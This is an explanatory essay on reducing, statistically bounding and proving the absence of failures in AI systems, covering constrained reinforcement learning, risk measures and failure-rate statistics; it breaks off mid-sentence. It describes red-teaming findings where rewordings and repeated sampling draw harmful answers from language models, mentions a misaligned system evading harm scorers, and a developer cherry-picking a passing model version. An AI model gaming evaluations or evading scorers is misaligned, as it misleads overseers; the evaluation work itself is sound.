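# Reducing the Frequency of Bad Behavior in AI Systems and Demonstrating Its Absence

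## Fewer failures, a bounded failure rate, and no failures

Developers train AI systems to behave badly less often. After a round of training, they can often show that a chatbot gives out instructions for weapons, or that a delivery robot hits pedestrians, more rarely than before. Showing that a system never does these things takes different evidence. The difference matters to anyone who has to deploy, insure or regulate the system, because they can know that a new model is much safer than the old one without knowing how often it fails.

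Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for success at its task, and adjusts itself to get more of it. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, and AI companies use it to steer language models toward answers that people prefer. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms mainly optimize task performance and do not guarantee that the resulting behavior respects a safety limit, during training or after deployment. Anyone who wants such a guarantee has to add something to the method, and must first state exactly what the guarantee covers.

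### Policies, runs, costs and inputs

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. In current systems it is usually a trained neural network, and it usually involves chance, so the same state can lead to different actions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Following a policy from a starting state produces a run, which is the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on until the episode ends. For a chatbot, the starting state is the user's opening message and the run is the whole conversation.

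This description represents harm as a cost, a non-negative number that the designer keeps separate from the reward. A robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends scraping against a wall. A failure is a cruder notion, one occurrence of a behavior that someone has defined in advance as unacceptable. Some definitions are precise. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Failure is defined less precisely for chatbots, and researchers often have a second model score each answer and count those above a threshold as failures, so the number of failures depends on the threshold.

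Two systems with the same average cost can fail at very different rates. Suppose each step a robot spends touching a wall has a cost of 1. One robot touches the wall for a single step in one run out of every hundred. Another stays clear of it in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and scrapes along it for a hundred steps in the remaining run. Both have an average cost of 0.01 per run, but the first fails a hundred times as often. More generally, Mestres and colleagues note that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of failure. Wachi and colleagues spell out a one-way connection between the two: the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. A tight enough limit on average cost therefore does cap the failure rate, though the cap may be much lower than needed.

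Inputs come from a probability distribution D over starting states, such as the mix of messages that users send or of street scenes that a car encounters. The policy fails with probability p(x) when it starts from input x. The failure rate r is the average of p(x) over inputs from D.

### Three claims

A reduction claim is that the failure rate is lower than it was, or lower than another system's. A bound claim is that the failure rate is at most some number ε, with confidence 1 − δ. An absence claim is that no failure can occur in any situation in a stated set X. The first two claims concern a rate averaged over situations, while an absence claim covers every situation in X.

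| Claim | In symbols | Inputs | The model's own randomness | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | r(new) < r(old) | averaged over D | averaged | two, compared on the same D |
| Bound | r ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − δ | averaged over D | averaged | the one under test |
| Absence | p(x) = 0 for every x in X | every input in X | every output the model can produce | the one under analysis |

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) makes a closely related distinction between methods that (1) encourage a robot to respect a limit (for example, by penalizing it for crossing the limit), (2) make it respect the limit with at least a stated probability, and (3) guarantee that it always does. These three levels of safety describe the robot itself. In addition to ε, which describes the system, a bound claim includes δ, which describes how confident the evidence allows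 us to be. A tester can therefore reduce δ by running more trials, without changing the system.

### A million conversations a day

Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day and fails in one out of every 10,000, or about 100 a day. The developer retrains it, and with the same mix of users it now fails about 10 times a day, or once in every 100,000 conversations. The claim that failures have fallen is true, and the reduction is worth having because about 90 fewer conversations go wrong each day.

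The absence claim was false at 100 failures a day and is still false at 10. The developer can now defend a bound claim with a smaller ε than before, but yesterday's count of ten failures in a million is not yet a bound, because tomorrow's might be six or fifteen. Someone still has to choose a confidence level and calculate an upper limit, which will be somewhat above ten per million.

The ten failures are so dependable because the chatbot handles so many queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write the chance of at least one failure in n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the failure probability of the i-th query. For the retrained chatbot, this chance is more than 99.99 percent per day, so a day without a failure would occur about once in sixty years. At one failure in a million queries, the expected number is still one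 a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to argue that even very rare behaviors will occur in deployment. At one in a billion, the average wait for a failure is 1,000 days, so the operator's log could show no failures for years even though the claim of absence was false.

A small test would probably miss all of this. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. In a test of 1,000 conversations, the chance of seeing no failures is about 90 percent before retraining and about 99 percent after. Most likely neither version would fail during the test, and the tester would have no evidence even that retraining had reduced the failure rate.

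Whether a claim of reduction is true depends on which inputs D covers. Suppose 1,000 of the million daily conversations are about medicine doses, and retraining raises the failures among them from 2 a day to 5 while cutting failures everywhere else from 98 to 5. The total falls from 100 to 10, but the failure rate in conversations about doses rises from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, so the claim is false if D includes only those conversations. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a query could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

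The model's own randomness matters just as much, and a test that asks each question once hardly measures it. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, with no trick wording, to five small, safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful one. When it answered each request 10,000 times using random sampling, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The second figure shows how many requests had a small but nonzero probability of failure. It is not a failure rate, since a request counts even if 9,999 of its answers were harmless. Any claim about how often a model fails also depends on the sampling settings. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model on one prompt at two values of the temperature, the setting that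 controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

A failure rate also depends on the period it covers. Some of the safety constraints that Wachi and colleagues survey apply to each step and others to the whole run, and a per-step rate can't be substituted for a per-run rate. A robot that fails with probability one in 1,000 at every step, independently, completes a 1,000-step run without failing only about 37 percent of the time. Over longer periods, D changes as users change what they ask, and developers change the model. Testers who have established a bound for one version need a new bound for the next, or an argument for why the old evidence carries over.

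### Why testing cannot establish absence

The best-known remark on this subject comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote of ordinary software in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing a program serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" He gave it as a corollary to a section on the reliability of mechanisms.

The mechanism was a circuit in a computer at Dijkstra's university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers, and he asked how anyone could know that it worked. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, at some tens of microseconds each. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be right. Testing a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases.

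Dijkstra argued that no one can convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs, and that the only hope is to open it and reason from its structure. His *Structured programming*, a working paper from the same month, repeats this sentence and applies it to software, arguing that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. It also notes that a large program goes through many versions, which Dijkstra wanted to share components so that they could also share proofs. Retraining a neural network can change all of its weights at once, leaving no unchanged component to which an old proof would still apply.

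A claim that a system has no failures covers every input in X, so a single failure on any of those inputs disproves it. A success shows only that the system did not fail on that occasion, and the rest of X remains untested. Corso and colleagues write that proving the absence of failures by black-box testing may require a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of samples. They therefore treat finding a failure and estimating its probability as tasks for testing, and leave the proof that none exists to formal verification, which works from a mathematical model of the system and has trouble with large systems.

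Testing can sometimes show the absence of bugs. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying them all, and that even with infinitely many inputs, tests rule out bugs on the ones tried. This holds for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model that samples its answers may still fail on a prompt it has passed any number of times. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average, it has about a 90% chance of producing 1,000 harmless answers in a row.

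Nazeri and colleagues found such a case. They gave a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt asking for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of a short list of forbidden terms. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) produced no harmful answers, so the estimated failure rate was zero. With the same budget, they also searched the tree of possible answers for harmful branches and added up the probabilities the model assigned to them. At the highest temperature they tried, this proved that the failure probability was at least about four in ten million. Sampling would have needed millions of answers to find a failure. The search gives only a lower bound on the failure probability, so it can disprove a claim that a model has no failures but can't prove one.

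People who work on AI safety disagree about which of these claims to aim for. Advocates of safety training want to reduce the failure rate as far as possible, arguing that each failure avoided prevents harm. Those who favor statistical bounds want an upper limit on the failure rate, with a stated confidence level, before a system goes into use. Proponents of formal verification hold that some failures are grave enough to require proof that they cannot occur. Red-teamers, who deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail, want to find the worst failures before an attacker does.

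## The case for lowering the failure rate through training

People who favor safety training treat safety as a matter of degree. They count it as progress when a system fails less often or when each failure does less harm. Reliability engineers reason similarly about brakes and power stations. They expect every part to fail eventually, so they estimate how often it will fail and how much damage that would do, then spend money where it prevents the most harm.

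On this view, every useful system carries some risk. A delivery robot could avoid all collisions by never leaving the depot, and a chatbot could avoid giving out weapons instructions by refusing every question, but neither would be useful. In practice, developers choose between systems that fail at different rates, and training can lower the rate now. Retraining the chatbot described earlier prevented about 90 failures a day. If its developer had kept the old version running for a year while waiting for proof that the bad behavior was absent, users would have encountered about 33,000 more failures.

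Training also needs less groundwork than a proof. A developer needs a way to score harm and a place for the system to practice, often a simulator, but not a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. Some harms are also matters of degree. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept a limit on the average for things like wear and tear or battery use, which are tolerable if infrequent, but they object to using the same kind of limit for collisions with people.

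### A budget for harm

The simplest way to train a robot to be careful is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it does harm. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that it is often more convenient to specify the reward and the limits on harm separately. They use the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework they credit to Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A CMDP adds a cost and a budget d. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a run under policy π, and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then to

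maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Many versions use a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so later rewards and costs count for less. There may also be several costs, each with its own budget.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price on cost. For a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can raise λ without limit and drive L to minus infinity. If the policy is within budget, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which makes L equal to R(π). Choosing the policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the original problem. For any fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximizing L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the original reward minus λ times the cost.

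It is usually easier to reverse the order, first finding the best policy for each Lagrange multiplier and then the multiplier that gives the lowest value. Swapping the order is valid because expected reward and expected cost are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, which makes the problem a linear program. Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under appropriate conditions, this program has the same value as its dual, the corresponding problem for the multipliers.

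### The best policy spends the budget

An agent with a single decision can choose a cautious action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, or a bold action, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Its expected cost must not exceed 0.2. If the agent is bold with probability p, its expected reward is 1 + p and its expected cost is p, so the best policy within the limit is to be bold 20 percent of the time, for an expected reward of 1.2. If a cost of 1 represents a failure, the correct solution to the problem the designer set fails in one run out of five.

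In general, an optimal policy keeps its expected cost below the budget only when no policy, however costly, has a higher expected reward. Suppose that a policy is below the budget and some riskier policy has a higher expected reward. The agent could follow the riskier policy on a small, randomly chosen fraction of runs. This would raise its expected reward, and if the fraction were small enough, its expected cost would stay within the budget, so the original policy was not optimal. When Achiam and colleagues trained agents on simulated tasks, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit in the simpler ones.

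The Lagrangian of the example is 1 + 0.2λ + (1 − λ)p. The best policy is always to be bold when the penalty λ is below 1, and always to be cautious when it is above 1. At exactly 1, every value of p gives 1.2, including p = 1, which has a cost five times the budget, so no fixed penalty singles out the 20 percent policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses a two-state example to make the general point that merging reward and cost into a single number can lose the solution, even with the right penalty. This is because an ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that involves no chance, while in some constrained problems every such policy falls short. The essay presents this as a difficulty for a narrow reading of the computer scientist Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis, on which one reward function is enough for any problem an agent might face. In practice,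 results can also be sensitive to the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, one of the simulated robots that Achiam and colleagues trained incurred huge costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

Little randomness is needed, however. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* has a similar result for long-run averages: an agent with K constraints needs to randomize in at most K states. With one budget, an agent can be predictable in every state but one. Some engineers would reject even that, because it is hard to explain a decision made by chance or to hold anyone accountable for it. In the example, ruling out chance leaves only the cautious action,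 which has a reward of 1.

A limit on average cost also allows an agent to exceed the limit in some situations if it stays far enough below it in others. Suppose half of a robot's runs start in a warehouse and half in a hospital. Acting boldly has a cost of 1 in both places, but it adds 2 to the reward in the warehouse and 10 in the hospital. If the average cost can be at most 0.5, the best policy is to always be bold in the hospital and never in the warehouse. This policy meets the limit on average, but its cost in the hospital is twice the limit. If the robot worked only in the hospital, the same limit would allow it to be bold half the time.

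This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that when limits are set on expected frequencies, a problem's only optimal policy can violate the principle, and that limits on individual runs avoid this. A hospital that buys the robot should therefore ask for the limit to be set on hospital runs alone.

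### How constrained policy optimization works

Many algorithms adjust λ during training, raising it while the measured cost is above the budget and lowering it while the cost is below. The final policy may be within the budget, but Achiam and colleagues point out that the policies before it aren't guaranteed to be, which matters if the robot is learning in a real factory. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), tries to keep every policy close to the budget.

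CPO first runs the current policy and records what happens. From this record, it estimates how much the reward and the cost would change if the policy shifted slightly. It then looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within the budget and stays close to the current policy. The new policy must stay close because the record covers only states that the current policy visits, and a very different policy would visit others. CPO measures how far apart the two policies are by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities, averaged over states.

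Solving this problem exactly for a neural network would take too much computation, so CPO approximates reward and cost with linear functions and the divergence with a quadratic. This leaves a small problem with one Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. CPO solves for these multipliers from scratch at every update, whereas the older methods adjust the previous values. Because the approximations may be inaccurate, CPO then shortens the step until the estimated cost is acceptable. If no nearby policy seems to meet the cost limit, it takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward.

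Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far an idealized update can overshoot:

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2η) · γ · a / (1 − γ)².

Here η is the largest divergence allowed in one update, and a is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. The formula shows why small updates are safer, but it can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400 times a. If a time step can cost at most 1, the discounted cost of a whole run can't exceed 100, so the formula rules nothing out unless a is below about 0.07. For extra safety, CPO can also add a cost to states from which a learned model predicts trouble soon. Even if all of this works perfectly, CPO only keeps expected cost within the budget, so it still allows failures that fit within that budget.

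### A budget of exactly zero

Wagner and colleagues restate the strict requirement that an agent never enter an unsafe state as an ordinary CMDP with a cost budget of d = 0, so existing algorithms for constrained problems can be applied to it. This works because a cost that is never negative and averages zero must be zero with probability one. Any positive cost that occurred with positive probability would pull the average above zero.

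An average cost of zero rules out terrible answers only if costs are never negative. If a language model's harmfulness score can go below zero for especially safe answers, a thousand very safe answers can cancel one terrible answer, and the average can be zero even though the terrible answer occurred. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of training methods that limit average harmfulness.

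If every failure has a positive cost, an expected cost of zero means that the failure rate r is zero. When the input distribution D gives every input in the set X a nonzero probability, this amounts to an absence claim for X. It does not cover inputs that D never produces. For example, a delivery robot could have an expected cost of zero in a simulator without children, but it might still run into a child outside the simulator.

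A small failure budget differs in kind from a zero budget because it still permits some failures. Wagner and colleagues argue that no positive threshold makes sense for catastrophic failures, and that researchers who choose one (25 is common in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks) confuse the definition of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. This is a fair criticism of anyone who calls a robot safe because it met such a threshold. Those who favor lowering the failure rate can reply that requiring zero failures (d = 0) does not by itself make a robot safer, and that a training method has to be judged by the policies it produces.

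Reaching zero is also hard. When CPO has a budget of zero and the current policy exceeds it, the recovery step can steer the agent away from a whole region of states because it still behaves badly there, even though it could have learned to act safely there and get more reward. Wagner and colleagues propose a method that requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the greatest cost reduction available nearby, leaving the rest of the step to improve reward. For an idealized version of this update, in problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that cost tends to zero if some policy has zero cost, though every policy along the way may still fail sometimes. For the version that runs on neural networks, they prove only that sufficiently small steps bring improvement.

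Some methods limit the total cost of each run instead of the average across runs. In one formulation that Wachi and colleagues survey, the total must stay within a threshold with probability one. *Saute RL* (2022) handles such problems by adding the remaining budget to the state, so that the policy can take it into account. The theory uses an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, which a large finite penalty usually approximates closely, though not in every setting. A limit on each run is stricter than a limit on the average, but it still permits harm up to the threshold. If each bold action costs 1 and the threshold is 5, the best policy may be bold five times in every run and still count as "almost surely safe", because its total cost never exceeds 5.

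### Measuring how bad the bad runs are

One loss of 100 adds as much to an average as a hundred losses of 1. Many people would rather have the small losses, and researchers have developed several ways to express that preference. From here on, C stands for the loss from a single run, which varies from run to run.

A chance constraint requires the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state to be at most some number ξ. It is the natural constraint for someone who cares about the failure rate, but it doesn't account for how bad the failures are. According to Wachi and colleagues, it is also hard to optimize directly, and most methods rely on approximations or extra assumptions.

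The entropic risk measure gives large costs exponentially more weight:

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βC)].

As β approaches zero, this approaches the ordinary average. As β grows, it approaches the worst cost that can occur.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of runs. It can also be written as the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + (1/α) · E[max(C − t, 0)].

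A training algorithm can adjust t and the policy together, so it doesn't have to identify the worst runs first. Liu and colleagues use the equivalent formula for rewards to train language models, averaging over the worst fraction of the answers to each prompt. Their model takes α as an input so that users can choose how cautious it is.

Suppose two policies have the same average loss. Policy A incurs a loss of 1 on 10 percent of its runs, and Policy B incurs a loss of 100 on 0.1 percent.

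| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Meets a chance constraint of 1% | no | yes |
| CVaR over the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 10 |
| Entropic risk at β = 0.1 | about 0.105 | about 31.4 |

For A, the worst 1 percent of runs all lose 1, so the CVaR is 1. For B, a tenth of the worst 1 percent lose 100 and the rest lose nothing, so the CVaR is 10. The gap is even larger under the entropic measure, because exp(βC) is about 1.1 for a loss of 1 and about 22,000 for a loss of 100. A is less risky by both measures, even though it fails a hundred times as often as B.

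That preference is sensible if 1 is a scratched wall and 100 is a broken leg, but it depends on what share of the worst runs CVaR averages over. Over the worst 10 percent of runs, A and B both have a CVaR of 1. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give the worst runs, since the right weight can't be derived mathematically.

Suppose a developer trains B to reduce CVaR over the worst 1 percent of runs, and the result is A. The developer can truthfully report that average harm in the worst runs has fallen by 90 percent, but it would be false to claim that the system now fails less often. This kind of caution replaces rare disasters with common mishaps, and it doesn't show that harm is absent. Neither CVaR nor entropic risk can be lower than average cost, so if costs are never negative, a value of zero for either measure again means that no harm occurs, and a positive value always means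 that some does.

### What "safe with high probability" means

Theorems about these methods often guarantee that a learner is safe "with high probability," but this is often not the probability of getting through a run without a failure.

A good example is the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which learns by acting in the world and must keep its expected cost within a budget throughout. It starts from a rough model of how the world responds to its actions and draws many random variations on that model. Before each run, it chooses a policy whose expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget under every variation. With enough variations, there is a high probability that at least one is close to the truth. The reduction in the budget covers the remaining difference, so the policy's expected cost in the real world is within the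 full budget. After the run, the algorithm uses the new data to correct the variations, which allows it to be less conservative next time.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm selects has an expected cost of at most d. The probability is over the data the learner collects and the variations it draws during learning, while the expected cost is an average over the starting state and random disturbances of a run. Vignola and colleagues say explicitly that their constraint does not guarantee that the cost of every run stays within d.

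Suppose δ is 0.025, a crash costs 1 and ends the run, and d is 0.2. If many laboratories each trained a robot this way, at least 95 percent of them should get a robot whose crash probability never exceeded 20 percent during training. The theorem sets no limit for the other laboratories. Before training begins, we can conclude only that the chance of a crash in a particular run is at most 24 percent (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1). Reducing δ to 0.0005 would raise the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent but would not change the 20 percent limit. When every failure costs at least 1, this guarantee is a bound claim with ε = d, except that the confidence comes from assumptions about the world as well as from data.

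The assumptions are substantial. Random disturbances must follow a bell curve. The real dynamics must differ from the initial model by no more than a known amount, under a mathematical measure that also requires a certain smoothness. At least one policy must stay within budget, with some margin, under every version of the dynamics that the initial model allows. Vignola and colleagues defend this last kind of requirement by noting that no one can certify any policy as safe without some assumptions about the unknown dynamics. They are right, but the 95 percent figure no longer applies if the robot meets a patch of ice that the model doesn't allow for.

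The number of variations the theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe the state. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice. On a real remote-controlled car, they used a small collection of neural networks instead of the type of model the theorem covers. The theorem explains why the design is reasonable, but the evidence that the car was safe comes from watching it drive.

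Other theorems have the same two layers but a different inner quantity. Mestres and colleagues allow a chance constraint, so the inner statement is about the probability that a run stays safe throughout. The outer probability covers training. If each update has a probability q of going wrong, the guarantee for K updates holds with probability at least 1 − Kq, which shrinks with every update. For 99 percent confidence over 1,000 updates, q can be at most one in 100,000. At that value, one of the theorem's two conditions on sample size requires about 258,000 runs per update to estimate the failure probability to within one percentage point. The other condition requires more runs as the number of parameters in the policy grows.

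Even then, the guarantee allows the constraint to be violated by a margin that depends on the estimation errors, unless the designer tightens the constraint by the same amount in advance. Mestres and colleagues used a practical version of the method to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they acknowledge that this version does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

In both cases, someone who wants to know how a particular trained robot behaves still has to run it and measure the results. In their experiments, Vignola and colleagues estimate expected cost by averaging over a finite number of separate evaluation runs, because computing it exactly would take infinitely many.

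## The case for statistical bounds on the failure rate

Measuring a trained system produces a count of failures. People who favor statistical bounds want the deployer to use that count to promise, before the system goes into use, that it will fail at most a certain number of times per million uses, with a stated confidence. A hospital or an insurer can multiply that rate by the expected volume of use to work out how much harm to prepare for. Knowing only that failures have fallen by 90 percent doesn't let them do this, because ten failures a day might remain, or ten thousand.

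A statistical bound is weaker than a proof because it allows for failures. Its advocates usually reply that nothing stronger is available. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) write in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that in general nobody can guarantee that a machine learning algorithm will never lead to undesirable behavior, so they try to prevent it with high probability.

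### Zero failures

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from D, runs the system once on each, and sees no failures. At a failure rate of r, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is less than δ whenever r is above 1 − δ^(1/n). So if the tester's policy is to report, after a clean test of this size, that

r ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n),

the chance of a false report is at most δ, whatever the true rate is.

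For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05. Its natural logarithm is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand recommended it to doctors in 1983 for interpreting studies in which a complication never occurred. After 520 clean trials, the limit is 0.57 percent. A limit of one in a million requires about three million clean trials, or 4.6 million for 99 percent confidence. The chatbot described earlier handles three million conversations in three days, but the failures counted in a test on live users harm those users.

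The 95 percent confidence level describes the tester's procedure, and it no longer holds if the tester can try again. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, all with failure rates just above 0.57 percent. Each has a 5 percent chance of getting through 520 trials without a failure, so there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If the developer releases that version and reports only its test, the bound is misleading. One remedy is to divide δ by the number of versions, which raises the bound to about 1.15 percent.

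### One failure or more

A test that finds failures can still support a bound. The usual method dates from a 1934 paper by Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson. If x of n trials fail, the upper limit is the rate p at which x or fewer failures would have had probability δ:

Σₖ₌₀ˣ (n choose k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ.

When x is zero, this is the formula for a clean test. The following limits are for 95 percent confidence.

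| Failures seen | Upper limit after 520 trials | Trials needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.91% | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 1.21% | 6.3 million |
| 10 | 3.2% | 17 million |

The retrained chatbot failed ten times in a million conversations, so its developer can claim a failure rate of at most 17 per million if the conversations were independent.

Some testers also want a lower limit, so they split the 5 percent between the two ends. For the chatbot, this gives a range of about 4.8 to 18.4 per million. Nazeri and colleagues use this version, so their upper limit after a test with no failures is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. One of their experiments was limited to 1,000 tokens, enough for about a dozen answers. None was harmful, and the upper limit on the failure probability was about 26 percent.

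### Trials that are not independent

These formulas assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 prompts, samples 100 answers to each, and finds nothing harmful. If the 3,000 answers were independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.1 percent. But if each prompt either always produces a failure or never does, 99 of its 100 answers add no information. The tester then effectively has only 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5 percent.

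Most cases fall between these extremes. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 answers count as about 275 independent ones, and the limit is about 1.1 percent. The correction is derived from the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide when no failures are observed.

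A language model's failure rate can vary enormously between different wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer at about one in eight million for the original wording and 28 percent for one of the rewordings. Someone who tested the original wording 10,000 times would almost certainly see no failures and would learn almost nothing about the other wording. Thousands of different prompts, sampled once each, are therefore a much better basis for a bound on r than thousands of answers to a few prompts.

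Errors in scoring can also affect every trial at once. If a scoring model detects only half of all failures, then after a test with no detected failures, the true upper bound on the failure rate is twice the calculated one. If the model never detects a certain kind of failure, more trials won't reveal it. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that scoring models are fallible, and that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behavior that they miss. Every bound also assumes that the system will receive the same mix of inputs in use as in the test.

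### Seldonian algorithms

A developer can make a statistical test part of the training method, so that a policy which fails the test never comes out. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure g of bad behavior, for which any value above zero is unacceptable. If S is the data and a(S) is the policy that the algorithm returns, the requirement is

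Pr(g(a(S)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm splits the data in two and uses one part to find a policy that performs well and seems likely to pass the test. It uses the other part to calculate an upper limit on g with confidence 1 − δ. If the limit is zero or lower, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found," which counts as safe. The limit has to be calculated on data the search hasn't used, because a search through many policies favors those that did well on its data by luck.

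Thomas and colleagues tried this on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy decided how much insulin to inject before a meal, and g measured whether low blood sugar was more prevalent than under the patient's initial policy. A standard algorithm often chose policies that increased it, even though its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never chose such a policy, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. By the rule of three, the chance of a harmful change for the simulated patient was therefore at most about 1.5 percent. Because the constraint only compared the new policy with the old one, a patient who already had dangerous episodes every week could go on having them without violating it.

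The guarantee covers runs of the algorithm, and runs that return no policy count as meeting it. If a training method never produces an acceptable policy, a test with δ at 0.05 will reject at least 95 percent of its policies. The requirement then holds even though every returned policy is bad. A hospital that receives a policy therefore can't conclude that it is 95 percent likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on how often the training method produces good policies.

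The choice of test matters most when failures are rare. Thomas and colleagues mention two ways to calculate the limit, Student's t-test and Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a developer scores each harmful answer 1 and every other answer 0, and all 4,000 test answers score 0. The t-test adds a margin proportional to the spread of the scores. Here the spread is zero, so the upper limit is also zero, and the test would seem to show that the system never gives harmful answers. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1, gives a limit of 1.9 percent, and the exact formula gives 0.075 percent. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as the t-test's assumption of a bell curve.

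Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the method to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then fine-tune a chatbot to be helpful while keeping its harm score low. The chatbot passes if a t-test puts its average harm score at or below a threshold. They set δ, the allowed probability of returning an unsafe model, to 0.1 and ran the procedure 30 times on a small model. It never returned a model that was unsafe by this measure. If the runs were independent, this result would put the failure rate below 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, just under the 10 percent the theorem allows. The real limit is probably higher, because they resampled the training sets from the same data, so the runs were not fully independent.

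This guarantee limits the average harm score, which can be low even if a few answers are very harmful. The training objective also doesn't make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. The harm scorer is trained only on comparisons between pairs of answers, so adding the same constant to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, had extra training terms that pushed the scores of harmful and harmless answers apart, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out. Their theorem also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts after deployment, and they note that adversaries could change that mix.

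### Conformal risk control

Instead of testing a policy and accepting or rejecting it, a deployer can add a filter and adjust it until failures are rare enough. The method in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) works for any system with a setting that makes it more cautious. Suppose a detector gives each of a chatbot's answers a risk score, and the chatbot sends only answers that score at or below a threshold τ. A failure is a harmful answer that gets sent. The deployer collects n examples, has people label them, and picks the highest τ for which

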